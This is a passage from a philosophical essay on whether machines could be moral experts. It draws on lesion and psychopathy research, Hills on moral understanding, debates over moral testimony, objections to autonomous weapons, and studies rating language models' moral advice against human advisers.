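| Non-moral | 18 | No significant difference |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | No significant difference |
| Personal, with agreement among the others (abandoning one's baby to avoid caring for it) | 8 | No difference: the patients always refused |
| Personal, with disagreement among the others (smothering one's baby to save several people) | 13 | The patients said yes more often |

In the last group, the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of agreeing to smother the baby, a patient would have about a 55% chance.

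Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, such as "don't harm people" and "save as many as you can". Both rules forbid abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it. But they conflict when smothering a baby would save other people, and the patients lacked the horror that leads many of us to refuse. In line with this explanation, the patients' judgments differed from other people's only when the rules conflicted, although healthy raters found the two groups of personal scenarios about equally upsetting.

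*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reviews further support from measurements of sweating. Healthy people who sweated more in response to such dilemmas were less willing to endorse harming someone for the greater good. Patients with this kind of damage endorsed the harm without any such response beforehand.

But six patients is a very small sample, and later critics have questioned the explanation. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. These patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. Koenigs and colleagues had already answered that such patients feel little for others but lose their tempers when provoked. That is plausible, but if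 it's right, the study concerns the loss of particular emotions and can't show how a being with no emotions would judge.

The damaged region may also regulate emotions, as Hu and Jiang (2014) propose in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, though they say its precise function is still unclear. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients were more likely than healthy people to reject harming one person to save others, and their skin responses showed more arousal. So something besides feeling probably also shapes these answers.

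Another difficulty is that the question "Would you …?" is about what people would do, not whether it would be right. The distinction matters because *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) reports that such traits affected people's choices but not their judgments of what was right.

Studies of how patients weigh intentions give better evidence than trolley problems that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people worse moral judges. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports that these patients judge acts mostly by their outcomes and neglect what the person intended. Someone who saw little wrong with a nurse's failed attempt to poison a patient, because the patient was unharmed, would be a poor judge on almost any moral theory.

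### Psychopaths often know the answers

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. If people need empathy and guilt to tell right from wrong, psychopaths should be bad at it.

The psychologist James Blair tested this with a distinction that children draw from about the age of three: talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but hitting somebody isn't all right whatever the teacher says. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample failed to separate the two kinds of rule. Surprisingly, they tended to say that breaking either kind was unacceptable, no matter who allowed it. Perhaps they couldn't see what was special about hurting people because they didn't empathise with the victims, or perhaps, as offenders, they were trying to make a good impression. *Can psychopathic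 offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task designed to make such tactics harder. Their total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, although some components of psychopathy were related to performance.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. Both correlations are small, and the larger accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. The analysis also treated utilitarian answers to the dilemmas as the unusual ones, so a utilitarian could conclude that psychopathic people judge slightly better than others. That implication should make even a utilitarian question how much the dilemmas reveal.

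A small average effect could hide larger ones. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy push moral decisions in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel out. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. It argues that psychopathy makes a difference when researchers ask separately about causing distress. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study suggesting that psychopathy affects people's own moral standards as well as their understanding of what society condemns.

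Still, most of these people could give ordinary answers to ordinary moral questions. Marshall and colleagues report one interpretation from an earlier study of offenders, that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. If so, feeling affects people's behavior more than their moral judgments. That gives some reason to think a robot without feelings could judge well, but psychopaths grew up among people who had the usual feelings and corrected them, and few psychopaths feel nothing at all.

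More importantly, neither the lesion studies nor the studies of psychopathy tested the kind of noticing Joan does on the train. The researchers described each case in writing, including who would get hurt, so participants didn't have to notice the harm themselves. A better test, which could also be given to a robot, would be to show people a film of an ordinary morning on a hospital ward, without telling them what to look for, and see who mentions the frightened man in the corner bed. If people with blunted feelings missed him but could describe his fear when asked, feeling would seem to matter mainly for attention.

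### A body with something to lose

Perhaps feelings matter because they belong to a living body that can come to harm. Sharkey draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the brain chemistry of attachment in mammals. Mammals avoid their own pain and are also distressed when their young are in danger. In people, this concern spreads to friends and strangers, and we come to enjoy approval and dread being shunned. Sharkey infers that existing robots have no concern to extend to others, because they can't care even about themselves.

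*How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (Van Grunsven, 2026) relies on a related theory, enactivism, which holds that minds are continuous with life. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so it perceives its surroundings from the start in terms of what it needs. A hungry animal, for example, sees an apple as something to eat. According to enactivism, nothing would stand out as important to a being without some concern of this kind.

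Churchland's account explains how we came to notice one another's needs, but it doesn't show that anything else able to notice them must have the same history. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, agrees that a moral agent needs a body and empathy, but describes both in ways a robot could satisfy. The body need only have real effects in the physical world, and its parts may be in different places. Empathy requires recognising that others have thoughts and needs of their own, and a robot might detect these from posture, signs of stress and tone of voice. In her example, the robot must be able to distinguish a toddler from a magazine rack before rushing to help. This is a low standard, because the hard cases are more like telling whether a man is embarrassed or tired.

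People notice needs that their own bodies have never had. A midwife who has never given birth can see that a woman in labour is frightened and not merely in pain. But the midwife has been frightened and in pain on other occasions, so her skill doesn't show that somebody could acquire it with no such experience. Robots would allow a cleaner comparison, because engineers could train two of them on the same human examples and give only one a body that it had to keep charged, cool and undamaged. If that robot then noticed people's needs better in unfamiliar situations, the enactivists would have some evidence for their view. If it did no better, having something to lose would look less important, although an enactivist could fairly reply that maintaining a machine is too little like staying alive to settle the question.

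### Growing up among people

A robot might also need to share our way of living, as McDowell's argument about forms of life suggests. In van Grunsven's version, a community trains its members' attention. If you see someone in an armchair with a book, you lower your voice without thinking, because you have learned what books and armchairs are for. She thinks we perceive people against a large background of such habits.

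A robot could presumably learn about armchairs by watching. A community's habits can also keep its members from perceiving other people properly. Van Grunsven's main example is that non-autistic people have long mistaken autistic people's movements and expressions for meaningless symptoms, with terrible results. She adds that a non-autistic parent can gradually learn to read an autistic child better. This seems to me to count against a strict requirement of shared life, since the parent doesn't have to become autistic to learn this.

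 The parent does share a home, meals and years of affection with the child, however, and a robot would start much further away.

Being an outsider has some advantages. A nurse from abroad may be the first to notice that the staff on her new ward talk over the heads of patients in wheelchairs. One could test whether being an outsider also harms a robot's moral perception by looking at where it makes mistakes. Suppose the mistakes cluster in situations that people seldom describe, such as sitting in silence with a widower. If more experience of these situations removes the mistakes, the robot only lacked examples. If they persist after it has spent years in people's homes, McDowell's view becomes more credible.

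### Whether there must be something it is like

Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with a toothache. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) lists several philosophers who think that a moral agent must have such states. Raffaele Rodogno, for instance, holds that understanding moral wrongness requires experiencing moral emotions, and Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". Such views are intuitive because a robot that has never felt shame seems to know only as much about shame as a person blind from birth knows about red.

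Semler replies that the abilities a moral agent needs don't require conscious experience. An agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions to act for a reason, but these need not feel like anything. In her example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country helps explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Moral concepts such as equality don't seem to involve a special feeling either. Semler does think a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, memory and so on. She also thinks that having a concept takes more than using the word correctly in familiar sentences.

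The Switzerland example is an easy case, though. The old man's shame is much more like a toothache, so a reader could accept everything Semler says about beliefs and still doubt that an unconscious robot would recognise shame however it was disguised.

No test of behaviour could settle the matter completely. A philosophical zombie that functioned exactly as Joan does, but had no experiences, would by definition offer its seat whenever she would. If we count only true judgments, as Driver does for the expert judge, the zombie is as much of an expert as Joan. But we can imagine such a being without knowing whether engineers could build one. Perhaps any machine as sensitive as Joan would be conscious too.

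Blindsight is a partial comparison. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object, yet guess its position correctly far more often than chance. They seldom use this information unless asked to guess. So people who lose conscious sight seem to lose with it some of the unprompted noticing that John lacks. It isn't clear that the missing experience is the cause, however, because the information is also less available to the rest of the mind. A robot might have that availability without the experience.

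In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler argues that existing AI systems fall short of moral agency for reasons other than consciousness, including a lack of moral understanding. She also thinks that an unconscious moral agent could not fill every role in the moral community. An old man may want somebody who is actually sorry for him. That would be a good reason to send a person instead of a robot, but it wouldn't show that the robot had misjudged what he needed.

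### Judges who have to look at the defendant

Van Grunsven, who writes about the courtroom, thinks that a good judge has to see the defendant as a particular person with a complicated life, and that this takes an ability to be affected by him. Programs that help to decide cases, which she calls artificial legal intelligence, either apply prewritten rules or learn patterns from earlier cases. Both kinds work with quantifiable data, and she fears that they will leave out whatever can't be quantified about a defendant. Something similar happened in American courts after the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which made sentencing so mechanical that federal officials wrote a computer program to do it.

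Suppose a man convicted of theft stares at the floor throughout his hearing. One judge thinks he is ashamed and gives him a lighter sentence. A program would not take shame into account unless someone had recorded it. But another judge might see contempt, and both judges could be wrong, because the man may be autistic or come from a family that taught him not to look officials in the eye.

Van Grunsven acknowledges this danger. The Americans with Disabilities Act required employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but in its first ten years in effect employers won 92% of the cases. She attributes this to judges failing to see disabled people properly. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since employers may have settled the cases they expected to lose, but it gives little reason to think human perception is a safe standard.

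Only part of van Grunsven's case against the programs depends on enactivism, namely her claim that machines can't perceive people morally because they can't be affected. A functionalist will ask what being affected adds if a program changes its recommendation in all the cases where a good judge would change hers, and van Grunsven doesn't really answer this. Her other worries are about institutions, and they would remain even if a program could perceive a defendant as clearly as any judge. A program that learns from past rulings tends to repeat them, whereas human judges mature, change their minds and retire. European law requires a human being to make the final decision, but people who work with machines often defer to them. And law schools may stop teaching students to attend closely to a case if the courts no longer reward it.

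She also suggests, tentatively, that a program without feelings could review a judge's decisions and point out likely failures of perception. It might find that the judge gives longer sentences to defendants who avoid her gaze. The judge could then look again, as the mother-in-law does in Murdoch's example.

### What each theory loses without feeling

If utilitarianism is correct, a robot needs moral perception only in the weak sense, and it doesn't need to feel anything itself if it can tell what people feel. Our horror at pushing someone off a bridge may even cause errors, in which case Koenigs's patients were closer to the truth than the healthy volunteers. But such patients also fail to attend to intentions, and a utilitarian needs to, because the nurse who tried and failed to poison her patient may try again.

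On a duty-based theory, a robot must notice that it is dealing with a promise or a refusal before it can apply any principle. Kant thought feelings could help with this, and he advised people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, so as to keep their sympathy alive. But he valued sympathy here as a means of doing one's duty, so a robot with another way of attending to the sick could manage without it. Feeling may have a larger role in Ross's theory, because he leaves conflicts between duties to intuition, and the patients gave their unusual answers in cases of conflict.

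For virtue ethicists, nothing else can substitute for feeling, since Aristotle's good person has the right feelings as well as the right judgments. The mother-in-law's conduct was faultless all along, so a theory on which only conduct and its results matter gives no reason to praise her second look. Virtue ethicists would say that she has become a better person. A robot could replace "childish" with "spontaneous" in its description of the young woman, and the description might then be more accurate, but it is doubtful that this would amount to seeing her lovingly.

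Particularism requires the most of perception, because the robot must also see the old man's humiliation as a reason. Koenigs's patients answered normally in easy cases, where familiar rules agreed, but diverged from other people where the rules conflicted. If knowing the rules kept the patients' judgment normal, a robot with neither feelings nor rules to rely on could go wrong in the easy cases too. That risk would remain even if, as a particularist may say, the rules never made the easy answers right.

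## Whether reliable verdicts are enough for expertise

Suppose engineers overcame every difficulty described so far, and the old man's robot always reached the right verdict. It would be right about when to leave the tablets on the tray and when to try again, and just as reliable about wars and inheritance disputes. How anyone could confirm this is a separate problem. Driver requires only that an expert judge reach true moral judgments more often than other people, so the robot would qualify. But many philosophers would still hesitate to call it a moral expert. They might say that it doesn't understand its verdicts, that it can't act on them for the right reasons, or that nobody should take moral advice from something that has never lived.

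### Knowing what is right and understanding why

One night the old man weeps in front of a new carer and asks her not to tell anyone. She wonders whether to tell his daughter, and the robot advises her not to but gives no reason. If the carer trusts the robot and keeps quiet, she does the right thing, and she may even know that it is right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that someone in this position still lacks something valuable, which she calls moral understanding.

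Let *p* be a moral claim, here that telling the daughter would be wrong, and let *q* be the reason why it is true, here that the old man asked for secrecy. On Hills's account, the carer understands why *p* if she judges that *p*, judges that *q* is why *p*, and in suitable circumstances can do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude that *p* when she learns that *q*;
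4. conclude that *p′* when she learns that *q′*, where these are similar to *p* and *q* but not the same;
5. give *q* as the explanation when she learns that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when she learns that *p′*.

For example, the old man might leave his will open on the table while the carer is dusting. He hasn't asked her to keep it secret, but she should still work out that she mustn't tell his grandson what is in it. If the robot had added "because he asked you not to", she would have known why she should keep quiet about the weeping, but she might still have told the grandson about the will. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how. Nobody learns to swim just by hearing how it is done, and people usually have to develop the six abilities through practice.

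Moral testimony is telling someone that something is right or wrong, and it is pure when the speaker gives no reasons. Hills thinks that relying on pure testimony falls short even when the speaker is right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who means well but gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He isn't responding to what makes it right, so in her view his action has no moral worth. A virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly, and will usually want to talk a problem through instead of taking someone's word.

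But Hills allows that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. Similarly, a temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one had better not start. The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and so ought to believe the women he knows when they call a man sexist. Compared with a robot that is always right, we are all in Peter's position, so Hills's concession would cover a great many cases.

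Her criticism might also apply to the robot. If it learned its verdicts from cases that ethicists had labelled, it relied entirely on their judgement. That would matter less if it had used the labels to develop the six abilities, as children use what their parents tell them.

### Which of these abilities a machine could show

Hills explains understanding in terms of abilities, so we can check whether a machine has each one. MedEthEx, the program for cases where patients refuse treatment, can draw conclusions from reasons in new cases, but only within its narrow field. Its makers could easily have it display the part of its rule that settled a case, which would be a crude explanation. But it can't follow a nurse's explanation or put its own into different words. Guarini's network also reaches verdicts in new cases but doesn't explain them.

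Programs that handle ordinary language can produce explanations and rephrase them, so none of the six abilities seems beyond machines in principle. It is harder to tell whether a robot reached its verdict for the reason it gives, since it might compose a plausible reason afterwards, as people often do. The carer could check by changing the facts. If the old man says he'd be glad for his daughter to know, a robot that had relied on his request should change its advice. If it still recommends silence and cites his request, it can't use the reason it gives.

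Even a robot that gave only verdicts could teach the carer a good deal. She could ask whether it would be wrong to tell the daughter if he hadn't asked for secrecy, if the daughter already knew, or if he had talked of killing himself. Every answer would be right, so with enough of them she could work out what the original verdict depended on. But she would have to think of the useful variations herself, which already requires some moral understanding.

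*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defends a simpler account, on which moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. On this view, Julie, who does the right thing but can say only that it was right, may still understand morality. The robot would understand it too, if a machine can know anything. The paper also objects that Hills's account can't explain why first-personal experience matters for achieving moral understanding. The importance of experience might count against the robot, which has never had a friend betray its confidence, unless experience is only the usual way for people to acquire the ability. In that case, a robot that already has the ability doesn't need the experience.

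### Taking someone's word for it

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) denies that moral testimony poses any general problem. She thinks its critics rely on peculiar examples. In one, Sam sees a child drowning but can't decide whether to ruin his expensive suit, so he rings a friend, who tells him to save the child. In another, which comes from Hills, Eleanor begins to have doubts about eating meat. Instead of thinking about it, she asks a friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it.

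Sliwa agrees that something is wrong in both cases but doesn't think the testimony is the problem. Sam should have known the answer already. Eleanor's question is so controversial that she has no good reason to trust this friend over the many sensible people who disagree. She is like the owner of a disputed Monet who believes whichever expert he happens to ask. In other cases that seem troubling, people ask for advice so they can blame somebody else if things go badly.

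Relying on moral testimony seems fine in more ordinary cases. A couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They don't trust their own judgment because they have money at stake, so they ask a friend. If they kept thinking after the friend answered, they might only talk themselves out of good advice. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading X-rays, which people do better with experience. A beginner who takes an expert's word may gradually learn to see what the expert sees, so testimony can lead to understanding.

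A robot that was always right would help separate these explanations. If Eleanor knew how reliable it was, she could ask it about meat, and the controversy among humans would no longer give her reason to doubt the answer. Many people would probably still feel that something was missing, because she would be giving up meat without seeing anything wrong with eating it. This suggests that Hills has identified a real loss. But Sliwa can reply that Eleanor lacked understanding before she asked, so the robot took nothing away from her. Eleanor, not the robot, would be at fault if she let its answer end her curiosity.

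Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the usual objections to moral testimony, including the one based on understanding, and offers a different one. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) explain it in *Rage against the authority machines*, everyone has a duty to take part in a community's moral thinking, and people who always defer are free-riding on those who do the work. Their deference also leaves fewer people to notice when an authority is wrong, and if every household obeyed the same robot, there might be nobody left to notice. A robot that never made mistakes would remove that danger, but people would be unwise to stop checking its verdicts just because the manufacturer promised they would always be right.

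It is also unclear whether a machine can give testimony. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) points out that on most accounts testimony requires an intention to communicate something, and that present AI systems probably have no intentions. Bell suggests reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers where the comparison is useful. It seems useful here, since Hills's complaint concerns the listener. The carer would lack a reason for keeping quiet whether her instructions came from a wise aunt or from a machine with no mind.

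### Killing for the right reasons

The old man's carer could learn the reasons for a verdict and then act on them. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser doubt that a machine could ever do this. They give two arguments against autonomous weapons, which would select and kill people without a human making each decision.

One argument is that moral judgment is uncodifiable, so a weapon that follows rules will sometimes go wrong. A weapon whose verdicts were always right would escape this objection, but not their other argument, which we can set out as follows:

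1. Anyone who decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons, such as that the target is a combatant who threatens innocent people.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have certain attitudes. It must have suitable beliefs and desires, or at least take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So a machine that decides to kill never does so for the right reasons.
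5. So there is a moral objection to using such a machine, even if it kills only people whom a good soldier would also have killed.

They defend the first step with examples of human soldiers. A racist joins a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group, but he obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets. A sociopath obeys the same laws, although moral reasons mean nothing to him. Many of us would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and more uneasy about recruiting an army of such men. Thinkers in the just war tradition, which goes back to Augustine, have also long called for right intention as well as a just cause.

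The racist is a poor comparison because he has a bad reason for killing, while the machine has no reason at all. The sociopath is closer, but some of our unease about him is surely fear of what he'll do when nobody is watching. We would have no grounds for that fear with a weapon that always chose correctly, and it is hard to say how much unease would remain.

The third step is controversial too. Suppose the weapon holds its fire because a child has walked into view, and would have fired otherwise. A functionalist will say that it detected the child and had the goal of sparing children, and that this is enough for it to have a belief and a desire. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that an agent who takes something as a reason must have some further attitude towards it. On one account they mention, the consideration strikes the agent as salient, so that she finds herself thinking about it.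 But they assume rather quickly that no machine could be in a state like that.

They also accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, whereas a clever one might recognise civilians and spare them. The objection applies only to the clever mine, because only that mine chooses whom to kill, but they admit that sparing civilians would still be a moral improvement.

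Utilitarians can reject the first step. On their view, whether an act is right depends on its results, not on the agent's motive. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, wrote that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. A good motive matters to a utilitarian mainly because people who have one tend to behave well in future, and we have already supposed that the robot will. If an autonomous weapon would kill three civilians where conscientious soldiers would kill eight, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser might agree with utilitarians that the weapon should be used. If the numbers were equal, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would have a reason to send the soldiers, while a utilitarian might send the weapon because it can't be killed or traumatized.

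Other theories give motive a larger role. A Kantian could deny that the weapon's acts have any moral worth, though they could still be right on Hursthouse's definition. The philosopher Michael Slote goes further and holds that an act is right only if its motive is virtuous. If he is correct, a robot with no motives could never act rightly, though it could truthfully tell the carer that it would be right for her to keep the old man's secret.

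### Advice from someone who has lived

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, takes a different objection to moral machines from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. In his main example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment, Zack will probably live for another ten years, though not as well as before. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, but he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and can't decide whether to continue treatment. He describes the case to an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well that night.

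Sparrow thinks that Adam is foolish and shallow. Nobody would think that of a man who used an app to work out compound interest, or who followed a good mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. According to Sparrow, anyone could in theory do the sum or diagnose the engine, whereas a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Adam has to decide about his own father, and if he later regrets it, his remorse will be for what *he* did. Unlike the car owner, he can't console himself with the thought that he relied on the best advice available.

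Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets much of its force from the life of the person who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her mother might have something to say to Adam, while a glib acquaintance could use the same words and have nothing to say. We judge how committed people are to what they say by their lives, faces and tones of voice. A machine has no such life and no sufficiently expressive face, so Sparrow thinks that we could never distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and that neither word would apply. He concludes that "there is no such thing as 'ethical expertise'", though he allows that some people are more ethical than others.

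The example of Adam is less damaging to the case for machine moral expertise than it seems. His question is controversial, and he appears to want someone else to decide, so Sliwa could explain what is wrong without mentioning the app. If Adam had called a wise uncle, done what he said and slept just as soundly, he would have been just as shallow. Sparrow himself agrees that asking for advice can be a way of taking a decision seriously.

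The point about authority is better, but it mostly concerns which advice deserves our attention. We usually can't check whether a moral verdict is true, so the way an adviser has lived may be some of our best evidence that she knows what she is talking about. If we knew that a robot was always right, we wouldn't need this evidence. Sparrow would probably deny that we could know this, because he thinks we can't calculate how reliable someone is about ethics. But he also insists that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that Adam can't make his decision correct just by approving of it. If so, an adviser can be right more or less often, even if nobody can measure how often.

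Sparrow does identify something that the robot couldn't offer, which is experience of its own. The woman who made the decision about her mother can tell Adam how it changed her and how she has lived with it. The robot could only pass on what such people had said, even if it drew on a thousand of them.

Gogoshin's *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023), a reply to Sparrow, changes the story. In the new version, Adam has lived for a long time with an AI called Hal, which has observed him so closely that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distraught and has little time left to decide. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. He then realises that he was the person who knew his father best. Since Hal knows Adam best, he asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's. He accepts that he will be responsible for the result. Gogoshin expects us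 not to criticise Adam this time, and that seems right.

Gogoshin also discusses Sparrow's example of words with nobody behind them, a moral message on a tea towel. A person might know nothing about who put the message there and still conclude that she should take it seriously. Remorse helps keep people honest, but a machine might notice and respond to what matters morally without being able to feel remorse. Gogoshin adds that most of our moral mistakes come from weakness of will, selfishness and inattention, and it isn't obvious that machines would be especially prone to these.

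The new story answers Sparrow's claim that a dilemma belongs to a particular person, since Hal fits its advice to Adam and would advise somebody else differently. But it turns moral advice into a prediction about Adam. If Adam were greedy and wanted his inheritance, an accurate Hal would tell him to let his father die. A good adviser sometimes has to tell people that their values are wrong. Gogoshin acknowledges that Hal needn't have any values of its own, and that the story doesn't show that an AI can be an ethical expert.

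### An expert that gives no verdicts

SocrAI, the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed, would avoid several of these problems by never telling anyone what to do. It would test whether the user's view was plausible, make her aware of her limitations, and advise her on how to carry out her decision. If Adam consulted it, it might ask what his father would have wanted, and whether "quality of life" meant the same to the doctors as it did to Zack.

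Rodríguez‑López and Rueda argue that this would be enough to make SocrAI a moral expert. They use the philosopher Terrance McConnell's definition, under which an expert need only help people see their moral reasons more clearly. They don't claim that SocrAI would understand anything. If it points out a contradiction in Adam's reasoning and he then grasps it, he gains the understanding that Hills says is missing from pure testimony. SocrAI also gives no verdict for him to defer to.

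Landes and colleagues support this kind of design. They distinguish *authority machines*, whose advice users are meant to accept, from *inspiration machines*, which prompt users to work things out for themselves. They worry that authority machines will cause people to lose moral skills they no longer use, much as constant reliance on satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction. If the machine then broke down, its users would be no better at judging than before they had it, and perhaps worse. Rodríguez‑López and Rueda object that a similar worry, about moral advice in general, is an empirical claim with no data behind it. They also think someone with no time to consider the reasons may be wise to follow an adviser she has good grounds to trust.

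However, Landes and colleagues give an example that counts against calling SocrAI an expert. Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with a colleague, who tells her whenever they meet that her statistics are wrong. One day the joke makes her rethink her draft, and she finds a real mistake that he knew nothing about. So someone without expertise can improve another person's reasoning, and an assistant that asked Adam random questions might occasionally do the same.

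Defenders of SocrAI can answer that an expert has to help reliably. A good chess coach asks about the square that her pupil has overlooked. SocrAI would similarly have to notice that Adam hadn't mentioned his father's wishes, and ask about them rather than something irrelevant, such as the hospital car park. This would take skill, and it seems fair to call an assistant with that skill an expert of a kind. But it would need some sense of what matters morally in the case, so it couldn't be as neutral as its designers intend. Its questions also wouldn't be much use if the old man collapsed and the carer needed to know at once what to do.

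### Which kinds of expertise the objections affect

A robot's verdicts would be just as reliable if it lacked understanding or the right reasons, so neither Hills's account of understanding nor the argument about autonomous weapons counts against its being an expert judge. Sparrow's argument would count against it if reliability made no sense in ethics, but that is hard to reconcile with his belief that there are right answers.

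The weapons argument concerns the expert practitioner. If utilitarianism is correct, the robot can be an expert practitioner simply by doing what its verdicts require, but on Aristotle's view it would also have to act for the right reasons and from a settled character. Sparrow's claims about remorse also bear on whether a robot can be an expert practitioner. Hills's shopkeeper example shows that a lack of understanding can matter here too, if acting well requires seeing for oneself what makes an act right.

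An expert in moral analysis needs unusual insight into morality, so a robot that only produced verdicts would not be one, however reliable. SocrAI would come closer, since it is meant to clarify concepts and find faults in arguments. But it could do both without much insight into what morality is. Its main skill would be helping other people judge well, which doesn't fit neatly into any of Driver's three categories.

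## What tests of language models show about machine moral judgment

Nobody has built a robot whose moral verdicts are always right. But large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any moral question. These programs produce text in reply to text, and nobody designed them as moral judges. If a carer tells one about the old man's refusal, it will usually recommend something and explain why. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested how good these answers are, and estimated that the number of such papers was doubling about every 14 months.

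### Where a model's verdicts come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The text includes advice columns, novels and philosophy, so a model that predicts it well has to capture a good deal about what people condemn and excuse. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable answers. Finally, people compare answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Nobody has to state a moral theory, or score cases for harm and autonomy as MedEthEx required.

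In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall that until recently many people thought a machine would need a programmed moral theory or a special method of learning human values. But language models' general training turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning.

The last stage of training partly addresses Groff and Symons's worry about conformism, because it moves a model's output from what people typically write towards what they approve of. But people can approve of bad advice. A developer who chooses the raters and tells them what to reward also influences the model's moral verdicts, without having to defend a moral theory.

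### Whether people like the advice

The easiest way to test moral advice is to ask people what they think of it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without revealing which were which. The adults rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly. However, the human evaluations were a weak comparison because university undergraduates had written them, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* notes.

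In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Danica Dillion and three colleagues compared GPT models' moral reasoning with that of ordinary people and then of a philosopher. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters in the first study found a GPT model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the second study, 900 raters judged advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and found no significant difference in nuance. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, quotes another researcher, Maximilian Maier, who describes the advantage over Appiah as slight.

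In an early version of the paper, Dillion and her colleagues wrote that language models had in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. The ratings show that GPT-4o's advice wasn't obviously foolish. They would show expertise only if the raters could tell good moral advice from bad, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

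Style is one feature that can make bad advice attractive. An adviser who wrote warmly and seemed to weigh both sides would please most readers, even if he overlooked that the old man's daughter wanted to sell the house. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study that tried to remove differences in style. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before asking it about dilemmas from his column, and they recruited raters who had some knowledge and experience of ethical decisions. These precautions are sensible, but they can't remove every feature that makes bad advice attractive.

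A more basic reason is that developers train the models on people's ratings. If this training makes the answers that people like more likely, we should expect people to like the answers. The models may also have learned to make good moral judgments, but people's approval is weaker evidence that they have.

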